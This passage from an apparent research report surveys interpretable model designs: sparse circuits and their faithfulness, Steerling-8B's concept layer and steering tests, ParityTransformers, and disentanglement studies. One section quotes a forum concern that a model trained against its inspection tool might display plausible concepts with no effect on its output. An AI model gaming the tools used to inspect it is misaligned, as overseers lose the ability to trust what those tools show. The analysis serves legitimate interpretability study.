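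This is some of the most direct evidence that a designed structure can help people predict a model. The inputs were out-of-distribution for the task, the prediction followed from the mechanism, and the predicted answers were errors that nobody would expect from knowing Python. But this is only one case, and the researchers chose the circuit for its apparent simplicity. They give no success rate for the stray-bracket trick. They also didn't ask anyone to predict the model's errors without seeing the circuit, so it is unclear how much the circuit helped.

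The explanation also took more work than the three steps suggest. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. The researchers removed some parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that such changes can hide superposition, so they checked one case by replacing a later layer's contribution to the depth signal with a simple multiple of the earlier layer's. This raised the model's loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, which supports their view that the later layer mostly repeated the earlier one's signal. They doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without already knowing the task.

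### The same failure in dense models

Gao and colleagues then tested dense models of similar ability on the long lists. Because those models also failed, the researchers conclude that the error is not specific to sparse models.

The result is encouraging for using sparse models to study ordinary ones, because the weakness the researchers found in a sparse model also existed in dense models that they couldn't read. But sparse training did not prevent the error, and the same prediction was correct for both kinds of model. If sparse training has an advantage here, it is that the researchers got the idea of trying long lists from studying the circuit. A tester who had never looked inside either model might have had the same idea, since long inputs are an obvious thing to try. Measuring the advantage would require giving some people a sparse model and others a dense one, allowing them the same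 amount of time, and counting their correct predictions.

The shared failure also does not show that the dense models average their brackets, because many ways of counting would get worse on long lists. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models largely struggled with the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds. Models that struggle with the same tokens could easily share a failure even if they use different mechanisms.

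A more direct way to connect a sparse model to a dense one is to train them to correspond. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple translators, called bridges, that convert each layer's activations from one model to the other. They gave the models a double-quoted string, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single-quoted string, and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are only two examples, with hand-picked channels, but they suggest that a readable sparse model could help people edit a dense one.

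### When a small circuit misdescribes the model

All of this depends on the pruned circuit matching what the full model does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their check of this is imperfect. A stricter check, called causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value from some other input, instead of always using the average. It also swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. They say their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

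In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori looked for cases where this matters. Drori, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, trained two-layer sparse and dense models on simple children's stories and wrote his own version of the pruning method. The main result mostly held up. On two of the three tasks, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

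Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. In the ordinary version, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and uses "she" for a female name. In the nonsense version, the correct word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so a circuit for the nonsense task was harder to find, but Drori was worried that pruning could find one at all.

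Deleting nodes can create a behaviour because nodes often cancel each other out. Suppose four nodes change the score for "when" by +3, +2, −3 and −2. In the full model, these changes add up to zero. If the pruning method deletes the two negative nodes, the total becomes +5, and the circuit predicts "when" with high probability where the full model would not. A commenter on Drori's post described the same problem in other work on pruning, where deleting such nodes can produce almost any result.

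Parts of the circuits also changed roles during pruning. One node was positive for male names in the full model and near zero otherwise, but in the pruned circuit it was negative for female names. In another circuit, an attention head that focused on the person's name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all the words after pruning. The circuit still worked because the values the head averaged were close to zero for everything except names. A correct explanation of this pruned circuit would therefore be wrong about the full model.

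The most serious problem for prediction concerns sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Two rules fit all of these:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, samuel urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of them gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they followed the second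 rule.

This is the red-circle problem again, but in the explanation instead of the model. Someone who used such a circuit to predict the model's behavior would do well on familiar sentences but badly on new ones.

### What the replication leaves standing

Drori says that his results expose a flaw in the pruning method and are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. Some of his choices may also have made the problem worse. For example, Gao and colleagues set deleted nodes to the average, but Drori set them to zero because this gave him smaller circuits. He now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for the simple pronoun task. A researcher who replied to the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

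Another possible cause is a step that rescales activations to a standard size. With most nodes gone, the remaining activations are small, and the rescaling magnifies them, so a signal that is faint in the full model can determine the circuit's answer. When Drori held the rescaling at its original strength, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender sentences in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

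This criticism does little to weaken the bracket predictions, because Gao and colleagues confirmed the long-list failure in the full model. It is a bigger problem for the 16-fold difference in circuit size, which depends on pruning both models. Pruning might find false circuits in both and still leave the ratio about right, or it might favour one model. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a more faithful method.

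It may be hard to tell which method is more faithful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) used four automated methods to look for circuits in 14 tasks, running each method 30 times per task, and then tested the circuits on new inputs. Sometimes the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse, even when both circuits were the same size and came from the same method. One reply to Drori proposed a tougher test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to delete and which to leave running. A circuit that depends on a lucky set of deletions would be unlikely to pass.

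*Circuit Condensation* (2026) instead trains an existing model further to concentrate a behaviour into fewer components. The resulting circuits are small enough for researchers to test every subset of their parts, which is impractical for most circuits from ordinary models. But the extra training changes the model, so the circuits belong to the altered version.

### Describing single weights

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time in the full model. In *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could specify when a given weight matters.

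The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model on a large body of text, and noted where its predictions changed most. They gave those places to a language model, which wrote candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, they set the weight to zero everywhere except where the rule applied, then only where it applied.

For example, suppose deleting a weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 1, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 9, that recovers 10%. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes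 rules that succeed by covering nearly all of the text.

The rules had to pass on held-out text. The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse model, one of Drori's sparse models, Drori's dense model and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. In the sparse models, 17–35% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 5–9% in the dense ones. The researchers then scored each weight on ten separate samples of text and kept only those that reliably scored well. That left 12–31% in the sparse models and almost none in the dense ones.

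Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the sparse models always did better. The percentages are probably underestimates, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the score rose from −0.98 when rules could use only the current token to 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

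The comparison with dense models is imperfect, partly because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so deleting any one of them tends to have a tiny effect that is hard to separate from noise. Drori also didn't match his models for the number of nonzero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) makes a better-matched comparison for a different design, in which most weights can be nonzero but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer respond to a given token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which new passages would activate that neuron. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing.

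The single-weight descriptions have two limitations for predicting a sparse model's output. They describe when a weight matters but not what it does, so a reader who knows that a weight matters after `import` still can't tell which token it makes more likely. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also did not test whether the descriptions still hold on out-of-distribution text.

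## Building concept layers into language models

A concept layer can show which tokens a feature makes more likely, which the descriptions of single weights could not do. Its designers name the concepts before training and place them just before the model's output, so a reader can calculate how much each concept adds to any token's score.

Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs, works this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built and tested. It is a diffusion model that starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in any order, beginning with the token it is most confident about. It learned to do this by restoring hidden tokens in its training text. Most other language models, including GPT-2, write from left to right. Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because a concept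 often spans several tokens and a diffusion model works on a whole block at once, but they also tried their concept layer in left-to-right models.

### Labelling the training text

Nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work in three stages:

1. An open language model called Mistral-Small read 44 million short passages and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each, such as "gaming" and "random-generation" for a passage about a video game. This produced about 14 million different tags.
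2. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded groups whose members had little in common, and had Mistral-Small name and describe the rest. After merging near-duplicates, they had just over 33,000 concepts.
3. They trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign these concepts to any passage, and ran it on about 11 billion passages.

With a hundred or so extra labels for matters such as tone, the final list has 33,732 entries.

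Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, which were less precise than the original tags. Mistral-Small rated how clearly the tags and labels applied to their passages on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), where 2 means a weak or tangential link and 3 means "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62 and the annotator's labels 2.94. People who rated small samples from the first two stages scored them about 0.4 points higher than Mistral-Small did.

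Since a language model had named the concepts, Madsen and colleagues also checked whether people recognised them. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people named the lists without seeing the labels and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They said the words did in 55% of responses and rated them too incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated how well several names fitted the same words, without knowing where each name came from.

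| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' automatic label | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The automatic labels did well on this small sample, but the study tested them only as descriptions of text. The word lists came from the training data, so the labels would have scored the same even if Steerling-8B had learned nothing from them.

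### Splitting up a token's score

At each position in the text, the transformer produces a state, which in Steerling-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model multiplies the state by a set of weights for each possible token and adds up the results to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits the state into three parts:

- The known part is a sum of named concepts. Each concept has an embedding, a list of numbers the same length as the state, and the model multiplies it by an activation between 0 and 1.
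- The unlabelled part is a similar sum over about 101,000 further concepts that the model develops for itself during training. Nobody names them in advance.
- The residual is whatever remains of the state after subtracting the other two.

In the later versions of the model, at most 32 named and 128 unlabelled concepts can contribute at any position.

Because the last step only multiplies and adds, each part has its own exact share of the score. For a token y with output weights W_y,

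score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where k̂ is the known part, û the unlabelled part and ε the residual.

Suppose the state has just two numbers, (3, 2), and the output weights for the token "lease" are (2, 1). An ordinary model would compute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, while the concept layer splits the same 8 into parts.

| Part | Activation | Embedding | Share of the state | Adds to the score of "lease" |
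|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting a home (named) | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| Legal disputes (named) | 0.5 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.8 | (0.5, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Residual | | | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | | | (3, 2) | 8.0 |

A reader can see that "renting a home" accounts for 3.6 of the 8 points, and that removing it with the other rows held fixed would lower the score to 4.4. A sparse autoencoder fitted to an ordinary model can only approximate this table.

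The table makes only the model's last step readable. It doesn't explain why the activation for renting is 0.9. A small network computes that number from the state, which is the product of all the transformer's layers, and those layers are as hard to read as any other model's. Madsen and colleagues say that they guarantee answers to specific questions about an output and do not claim to explain every neuron or attention head.

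This limits how much the sum can help with prediction. Someone predicting how Steerling-8B will continue an untried prompt would first have to guess the activations, because the only sure way to get them is to run the model. The table is more useful for examining an output the model has already produced.

Guide Labs offers two other ways to trace an output. The first estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by gradually turning a blank into that word and adding up the changes in the score. A blank is a sensible starting point for this model because it saw blanks throughout its training. The second retrieves training passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues warn that this resemblance is not evidence that the passages caused the output.

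### Training the layer

The annotator labels whole passages, but the model has an activation for every token. Madsen and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − activation) over the passage's hidden tokens. With three such tokens and activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928. If the passage is labeled as containing the concept, one high activation is enough to make the concept loss small. The model therefore has to learn where in the passage the concept belongs without token-level labels.

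Two more losses shape the unlabelled part. One trains it to reproduce whatever the true labels leave out of the state, which shrinks the residual. The other penalises it for varying with the known part. To reduce leakage, the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels every time at the start of training, then about half the time, and phased this out in a second stage they call mid-training. They also switched off parts of the residual at random to discourage the model from relying on it. They considered removing the residual but kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

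### Guide Labs' four measures

Madsen and colleagues track interpretability with four numbers, all of which they measured on their own models:

- Concept loss is the error in predicting which labels apply to new passages.
- Independence loss is the strength of the linear relationship between the known and unlabelled parts, with 0 meaning none.
- Concept contribution is the share of a score that comes from named and unlabelled concepts together, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the "lease" example it is (5.6 + 1.6) / (5.6 + 1.6 + 0.8) = 0.9.
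- Known concept alignment takes the tokens that a concept's embedding favours most and asks Mistral-Small how well they match the concept's label, from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Better if | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
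| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The researchers also trained smaller models, both diffusion and left-to-right, and found that all four measures improved with more computing power. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with model size, and alignment mainly with the amount of training text. They used these trends to forecast results for Steerling-8B, which took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of the small models. It fell slightly short on contribution (0.876 against a forecast of 0.915) and alignment (3.77 against 3.87). For independence loss, a forecast from computing power alone gave 2.16, and one that considered model size and training text separately gave 0.62. The actual value was 1.55, better than the first forecast and worse than the second. Later training the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.863, so the named and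 unlabelled parts overlapped more than they had after pretraining.

A concept loss as low as 0.002 doesn't establish that a model detects most of the labels that apply to a passage. The loss is an average over 33,732 labels, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In one held-out test, the annotator assigned about eight labels per passage. If that is typical, a model that ignored the text and gave every label the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The loss does fall as models grow, so larger models are learning something about the labels.

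Concept contribution counts unlabelled concepts, so it would still be 0.9 in the "lease" example if all 7.2 points came from concepts without names. The alignment score depends on Mistral-Small, which also wrote the labels. None of the four measures can compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary model, because an ordinary model has no concept layer. They show that larger concept models score better than smaller ones, but not that the design makes a model easier to understand.

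### Do the labels name what drives the output?

When Guide Labs first released the model, a short forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected to training features to match labels. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the same tool people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to satisfy the tool, which here might mean displaying sensible concepts that have no effect on what it writes.

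The exact sum resolves part of this objection. Unlike the phrases in the first sheep-pain system, a concept that contributes 3.6 points to a score affects the output, and removing those points can change which token scores highest.

But the sum would be exact even if the labels or activations were wrong. Renaming "renting a home" to "volcanoes" would leave every number in the table the same. If the model gave renting an activation of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the concept would add only 0.4 points, but the residual would grow to 4.0 and the total would still be 8. Madsen and colleagues accept that a correct sum doesn't guarantee a correct label, because a concept can still leak.

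*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes properties that designers build into a model's architecture from those they only encourage by rewarding them during training. Built-in properties hold for every input, including out-of-distribution ones. In Steerling-8B, the sum is built in, but the link between a concept and its label comes from training and could fail on unfamiliar text.

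They also propose defining a label as correct if the model's value for the concept rises whenever a change to the input makes that concept stronger in a person's judgement. Enlarging an apple in a picture, for example, should raise the value for "size". How much it rises doesn't matter, because people have no natural unit for most concepts. To check a label in Steerling-8B, someone could rewrite a letter about a car loan as a letter about renting a flat and see whether the value for "renting a home" rises. They could then test a letter that mentions a landlord but isn't about renting, to see whether the value responds only to the word "landlord".

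### Evidence from steering

Steering is a test in the opposite direction. The researchers add a concept's embedding to the transformer's internal state while the model writes, then check whether the text turns to the labeled topic. Guide Labs reported a promising early result in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), which generated 2,000 passages for 100 concepts and had a language model score them. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84% of the original writing quality. Nguyen concluded that changing the concepts has "predictable effects".

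The later tests by Madsen and colleagues were less favourable. For each of 72 random concepts, they compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A language model scored each passage from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Version and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
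|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The rise from 0.033 to 1.072 is good evidence that many embeddings roughly match their labels, because at that stage nobody had trained the model to respond to steering. However, prompting gave a better balance of topic and quality. For about a third of the concepts, mainly less common ones, the concept's activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added its embedding to the model's state. This is possible because the weights that detect a concept are separate from the embedding that represents it.

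Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures to pretraining, which never included added embeddings. They therefore included four short phases of steering training in mid-training. In these phases, they added a concept's embedding at certain tokens, then rewarded the model for activating that concept and for favouring words common in passages labelled with it. In shorter runs, the combined score was 1.189 with the steering phases and 1.088 without them. The full mid-trained model scored 1.148, about the same as the earlier result for prompting.

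Steering training makes the model easier to control, but it also makes steering tests weaker evidence about the labels. A model trained to produce rental vocabulary whenever someone adds the renting embedding will pass a steering test even if that embedding plays a different role when nobody is steering. This is close to the warning in the forum post. The scores from before mid-training are therefore better evidence.

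Suppressing a concept also had effects that its label didn't predict. A concept's embedding raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, so subtracting it does the reverse. When the researchers subtracted "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by subtracting only from the scores of tokens that the concept raises. But in normal use the concept still lowers the scores of other tokens, and nobody could guess which ones from its name.

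Steering also can't show whether a concept activates on the right texts. An inspector who sees "renting a home" at 0.9 needs to know that the model detected renting. Steering shows only that turning the concept up makes the model write about renting.

### Features throughout the network

Some earlier language models put readable parts in different places than Steerling-8B does. Backpack language models (2023) give each word several vectors meant to capture its different senses. Codebook features (2023) add a large list of learned directions at every layer and let the model use only the few that best match its current state. This produced interpretable features in models of up to 410 million parameters, but storing and searching such long lists is slow.

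Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, address the cost with a design called the ParityTransformer. It replaces the learned directions with fixed ones that the computer can work out from a feature's number whenever it needs them, so it doesn't have to store them. The method writes the number in binary and, for each position in the state, counts the ones among certain digits. An even count gives a plus and an odd count a minus. In a small invented case with four positions, features 5 and 6 get these signs:

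| Digits to count | Feature 5 (101) | Feature 6 (110) |
|---|---|---|
| First | − | − |
| Second | + | − |
| First and third | + | − |
| All three | + | + |

The signs agree in two positions and differ in two, so the directions are at right angles and the features don't interfere. With many more features than positions, a little interference is unavoidable, but Mack and colleagues choose the digits to keep it below a fixed limit. In their larger model, whose state has 2,048 numbers, a feature present at strength 1 changes the reading of any other feature by at most about 0.045. In the pentagon arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found, the figure for neighbouring features was 0.31.

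The model has one of these bottlenecks before every MLP layer. To save time, it scores a first group of features, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those. The MLP layer receives a state rebuilt from only the selected features. The features are therefore part of the computation, as in Steerling-8B, and they operate throughout the network instead of only at the end.

None of these features has a name, though. The design fixes each feature's direction, and training determines what it represents. The hypothesis is that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will acquire interpretable meanings if only a few can be active at once. The results partly support this. Strong positive and strong negative values of the same feature usually represented unrelated things, so Mack and colleagues count them as two features.

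Unlike Guide Labs' design, ParityTransformers were compared with ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers trained ParityTransformers with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then trained ordinary transformers until they predicted text about equally well, and fitted sparse autoencoders to the ordinary models. They report that the ParityTransformers' features did at least as well as the autoencoders' features at identifying known properties of a text, did better in tests of steering and of fine-grained changes to the computation, and suffered less from absorption. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate on a case it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. These exceptions matter for prediction because the general feature's label doesn't mention them.

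This is stronger evidence for designed features than Guide Labs' measures, because the comparison was with an ordinary model of the same quality. But it covered only the features themselves, and Mack and colleagues did not measure whether access to them helps a person predict the model's output more accurately. They also estimate that the larger model takes 8–14 times as much computation to train as an ordinary one of similar ability.

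Neither design meets the standard set by Barbiero and colleagues, who consider a model interpretable for a given user if three premises hold: the model and the user agree on what each concept means, the concepts alone determine the output, and the rule that combines them is simple enough for the user to work through. Steerling-8B fails the second because its unlabelled concepts and its residual also affect the score. The ParityTransformer does not initially meet the first because it starts without any shared concepts.

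In a small controlled comparison, Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their premises performed as well as equivalent opaque ones, "without making any compromise on interpretability". They conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability results from how people design models and is not a law. A comparison this small can show that the tradeoff is avoidable in one setting, but not that it would disappear in a model the size of Steerling-8B, whose developers kept its residual because the model performed worse without it.

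## Separating factors and generalising to new combinations

Steerling-8B's designers tried to keep more than 33,000 topics separate, far too many to test every combination. Research on disentangled representations applies a similar idea to a few basic factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position. With so few factors, researchers can leave chosen combinations out of the training data and then test the model on them.

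Suppose a model stores shape in one variable and colour in another, and its training examples include red and green squares and blue circles and triangles, but no blue squares. According to the usual argument, it should handle its first blue square by combining what it learned about squares with what it learned about blue.

All the studies in this section measured whether models succeed on new combinations, which is a separate question from whether people can predict those successes and failures. None asked people to predict a model's answers, though some found patterns that could help them do so.

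### A grid with a missing cell

In an invented task, a model has to give each object a number, and the right answer is a value for the shape plus a value for the colour. Training covers eight of the nine combinations of shape and colour.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Square | 4 | 7 | held out |
| Triangle | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Changing red to blue adds 5 for both circles and triangles, so a blue square should get 4 + 5 = 9. A model that can only add a shape value to a colour value must give this answer once it fits the other eight cells. An unrestricted network could fit those eight cells and still output any value for the blue square.

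The arithmetic gives a simple guarantee, which holds under four assumptions:

- The right answer is a sum of one value per factor.
- The model can compute nothing except such sums.
- The model fits every trained cell exactly.
- Every shape and colour appears in training, and shared shapes or colours link all the trained cells, directly or through other cells.

The last assumption fails if the training data contain only red circles and blue squares, as in the sorting task at the start of the report. Adding red squares would link those two combinations and determine the answer for blue circles.

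A similar guarantee holds for other ways of combining factors if the designer knows the rule and builds it in. For example, multiplication of positive numbers becomes addition if the model works with their logarithms. But separate variables alone provide no such guarantee, because the layers after them can usually compute almost any function of shape and colour.

### Scoring disentanglement

One common score for disentanglement, known as DCI, measures how nearly each variable tracks a single factor. It uses pictures whose true factors are known. Researchers fit a simple model that predicts each factor from the variables, and its weights show how important each variable is for each factor. For one variable, let p be the list of shares of its importance that go to the K factors. Its score is

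D = 1 − H(p) / log K

where H(p) is the entropy of the shares, a measure of how spread out they are. With two factors, a variable used for only one scores 1, and a variable used equally for both scores 0. A 90–10 split scores 0.53. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the more important variables.

### High scores and failed combinations

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested the argument on autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into ten numbers and a decoder redraws the picture from them. Some versions had an added penalty that encouraged the numbers to vary independently. One of the two datasets showed white squares, ellipses and hearts of varying size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position on a black background.

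The researchers held out pictures in three ways. In the easiest test, they held out one narrow combination of all five factors, such as small ellipses at certain angles in the bottom right corner. In a harder one, they held out every picture with a square in the right half, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the hardest, they held out every picture with any shape in the right half. This last test requires more than recombining familiar factor values, since the models had never seen an object there.

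The autoencoders passed the easiest test and failed the other two, regardless of their disentanglement scores. Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values, which are perfectly separate by construction, but the decoder still couldn't draw a square on the right.

To rule out that redrawing was too easy, they also trained a model to change one property of a picture to match a second picture. This produced high disentanglement scores without any added penalty. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

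| Held out of training | Disentanglement score | Error on training pictures | Error on held-out pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Every combination of certain values | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A whole range of one factor | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The held-out pictures in the first row had a lower error than the training pictures, so they were apparently easy. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded there by producing pictures similar to those in training, which an entangled model can do just as well.

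The kind of error did depend on disentanglement. When asked for a square on the right, entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there, such as an ellipse. A forecaster could use this pattern to predict a model's error in advance. However, an auditor might find the wrong shape harder to notice than the blob, because a clean ellipse looks like a successful drawing.

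### Where the factors meet in the picture

The 2021 results did not show whether the encoder represented new combinations wrongly or the decoder drew them wrongly. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the variables directly. Infinitely many mixtures of the factors describe the same pictures equally well, so ordinary training doesn't determine which variables a model learns. They used the two-picture task for this reason. In the models they present, scores for how well the variables matched the true factors were typically above 0.95.

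The encoders also failed on held-out combinations, such as squares on the right or blue pill-shaped objects, shifting the variables towards values that belonged to familiar combinations. The same thing happened when Montero and colleagues dropped the decoder and trained networks to output the true factor values. The first stage of a concept bottleneck does the same job, so accurate labels on familiar pictures don't guarantee accurate labels on new combinations of the same concepts.

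All these failures involved combinations of an object's shape with its position or colour. The researchers suspected that these combinations were difficult because both factors affect the same pixels. For example, whether a pixel is white depends on both the object's shape and its position. A room's floor colour and wall colour, by contrast, affect different pixels, so a model can learn each separately. The researchers called factors that affect the same pixels interactive and those that affect different pixels non-interactive, and predicted that models would succeed on new combinations of non-interactive factors.

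The prediction was correct in both datasets tested. Models that had never seen warm floors with cold walls drew them properly, and so did models that had never seen certain shapes against a salmon background. A model with special variables for distinct kinds also failed on squares on the right, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that models struggle with shape because it comes in distinct kinds instead of varying smoothly.

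This is the closest either study came to predicting a model's behaviour. The forecast required knowing how the pictures were made, but not reading the model's variables. It also has an exception in a model whose decoder gives every pixel its own coordinates. After training on circles everywhere except the middle of the picture, this model encoded circles in the middle correctly, even though horizontal and vertical position jointly determine the pixels. A model with the same decoder failed when the object could be a triangle or a square.

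### Later layers mix the factors again

Even when the variables are right, the decoder can mix them together again. Liang, Qian and colleagues studied how this happens in a task with two factors in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025). A network receives a horizontal position x and a vertical position y through separate inputs and must draw a blurred dot at that position. Training includes every value of x and of y, but no dots in a central square.

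When asked for a dot in that square, the networks drew several dots at once. Liang and colleagues found that the output was roughly the sum of two others:

output(x, y) ≈ output(x, average y) + output(average x, y)

Here "average" means a blend of all the inputs seen in training for that coordinate. The network was combining memorised pictures that shared the requested x with others that shared the requested y. Applying the formula exactly requires running the network on the blended inputs. Without running it, one can still roughly predict that extra dots will appear in line with the requested one, at places the network saw in training.

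To see where the separation was lost, the researchers measured how much x and y overlapped in each layer. They moved the dot slightly in each direction and compared the resulting changes in the neurons. Their score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

where g_xx and g_yy are the squared sizes of the two changes and g_xy is their overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Moving the dot sideways changes them by (1, 0.5), and moving it upwards changes them by (0.5, 1). The overlap is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and each squared size is 1.25, so the score is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. It would be 1 with no overlap and 0.5 if the two changes were identical.

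The score fell gradually from layer to layer, and the networks' internal map of positions was heavily distorted around the hole in the training data. Liang and colleagues explain that each layer bends this map to fit the training pictures, and that nothing in training keeps x and y separate where there are no pictures.

They tried two remedies, both of which make the network represent each coordinate as a picture before combining them. The first changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y has its own picture-sized grid of weights, with two penalties to keep the grids simple. One penalty favours grids built from very few patterns, and the other discourages patterns that single out individual positions. The grids turned into stripes, vertical for x and horizontal for y. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on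 held-out ones. With both penalties, it had the lowest error on held-out positions and kept a low error on familiar ones.

The other remedy adds stripes to the training data without changing the architecture. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign instead of a dot at held-out positions, because it added the two stripes. A dot is closer to their product, since it is bright only where the stripes overlap. Adding some dots from outside the held-out region to the training data taught the network to draw dots inside it too.

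Training on stripes as well as dots greatly reduced the amount of data needed. For a picture N pixels wide, a network trained only on dots needed a number of examples proportional to N³ to place 90% of the dots correctly. A network trained on both needed about 2N stripes and 7N dots. Doubling the width therefore multiplied the data requirement by eight with dots alone, but only by two with stripes and dots.

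Both remedies worked, which supports the remixing explanation, but they also give the network extra help with how to draw each coordinate. Liang and colleagues don't claim that the remedies will work everywhere. The stripes require showing one factor without the other, and it is unclear what a picture of "square" with no position would look like.

### Whether more separation means better generalisation

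A model can become better at new combinations while its disentanglement score falls. In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed models that store each factor as one number so that they used a list of numbers per factor. They then trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled examples to read the factors from each representation. For one autoencoder, the classifier's accuracy on new combinations rose from 0.47 to 0.98, while the DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.65 to 0.31. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer lists help because they carry more information about each factor.

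High separation and good generalisation can also occur together. Another of their models, with 256 numbers per factor, had a DCI score of 0.89 and an accuracy of 0.90. But they split the pictures at random, so most held-out combinations probably had close neighbours in training, which makes the test easier than removing every square from half the picture.

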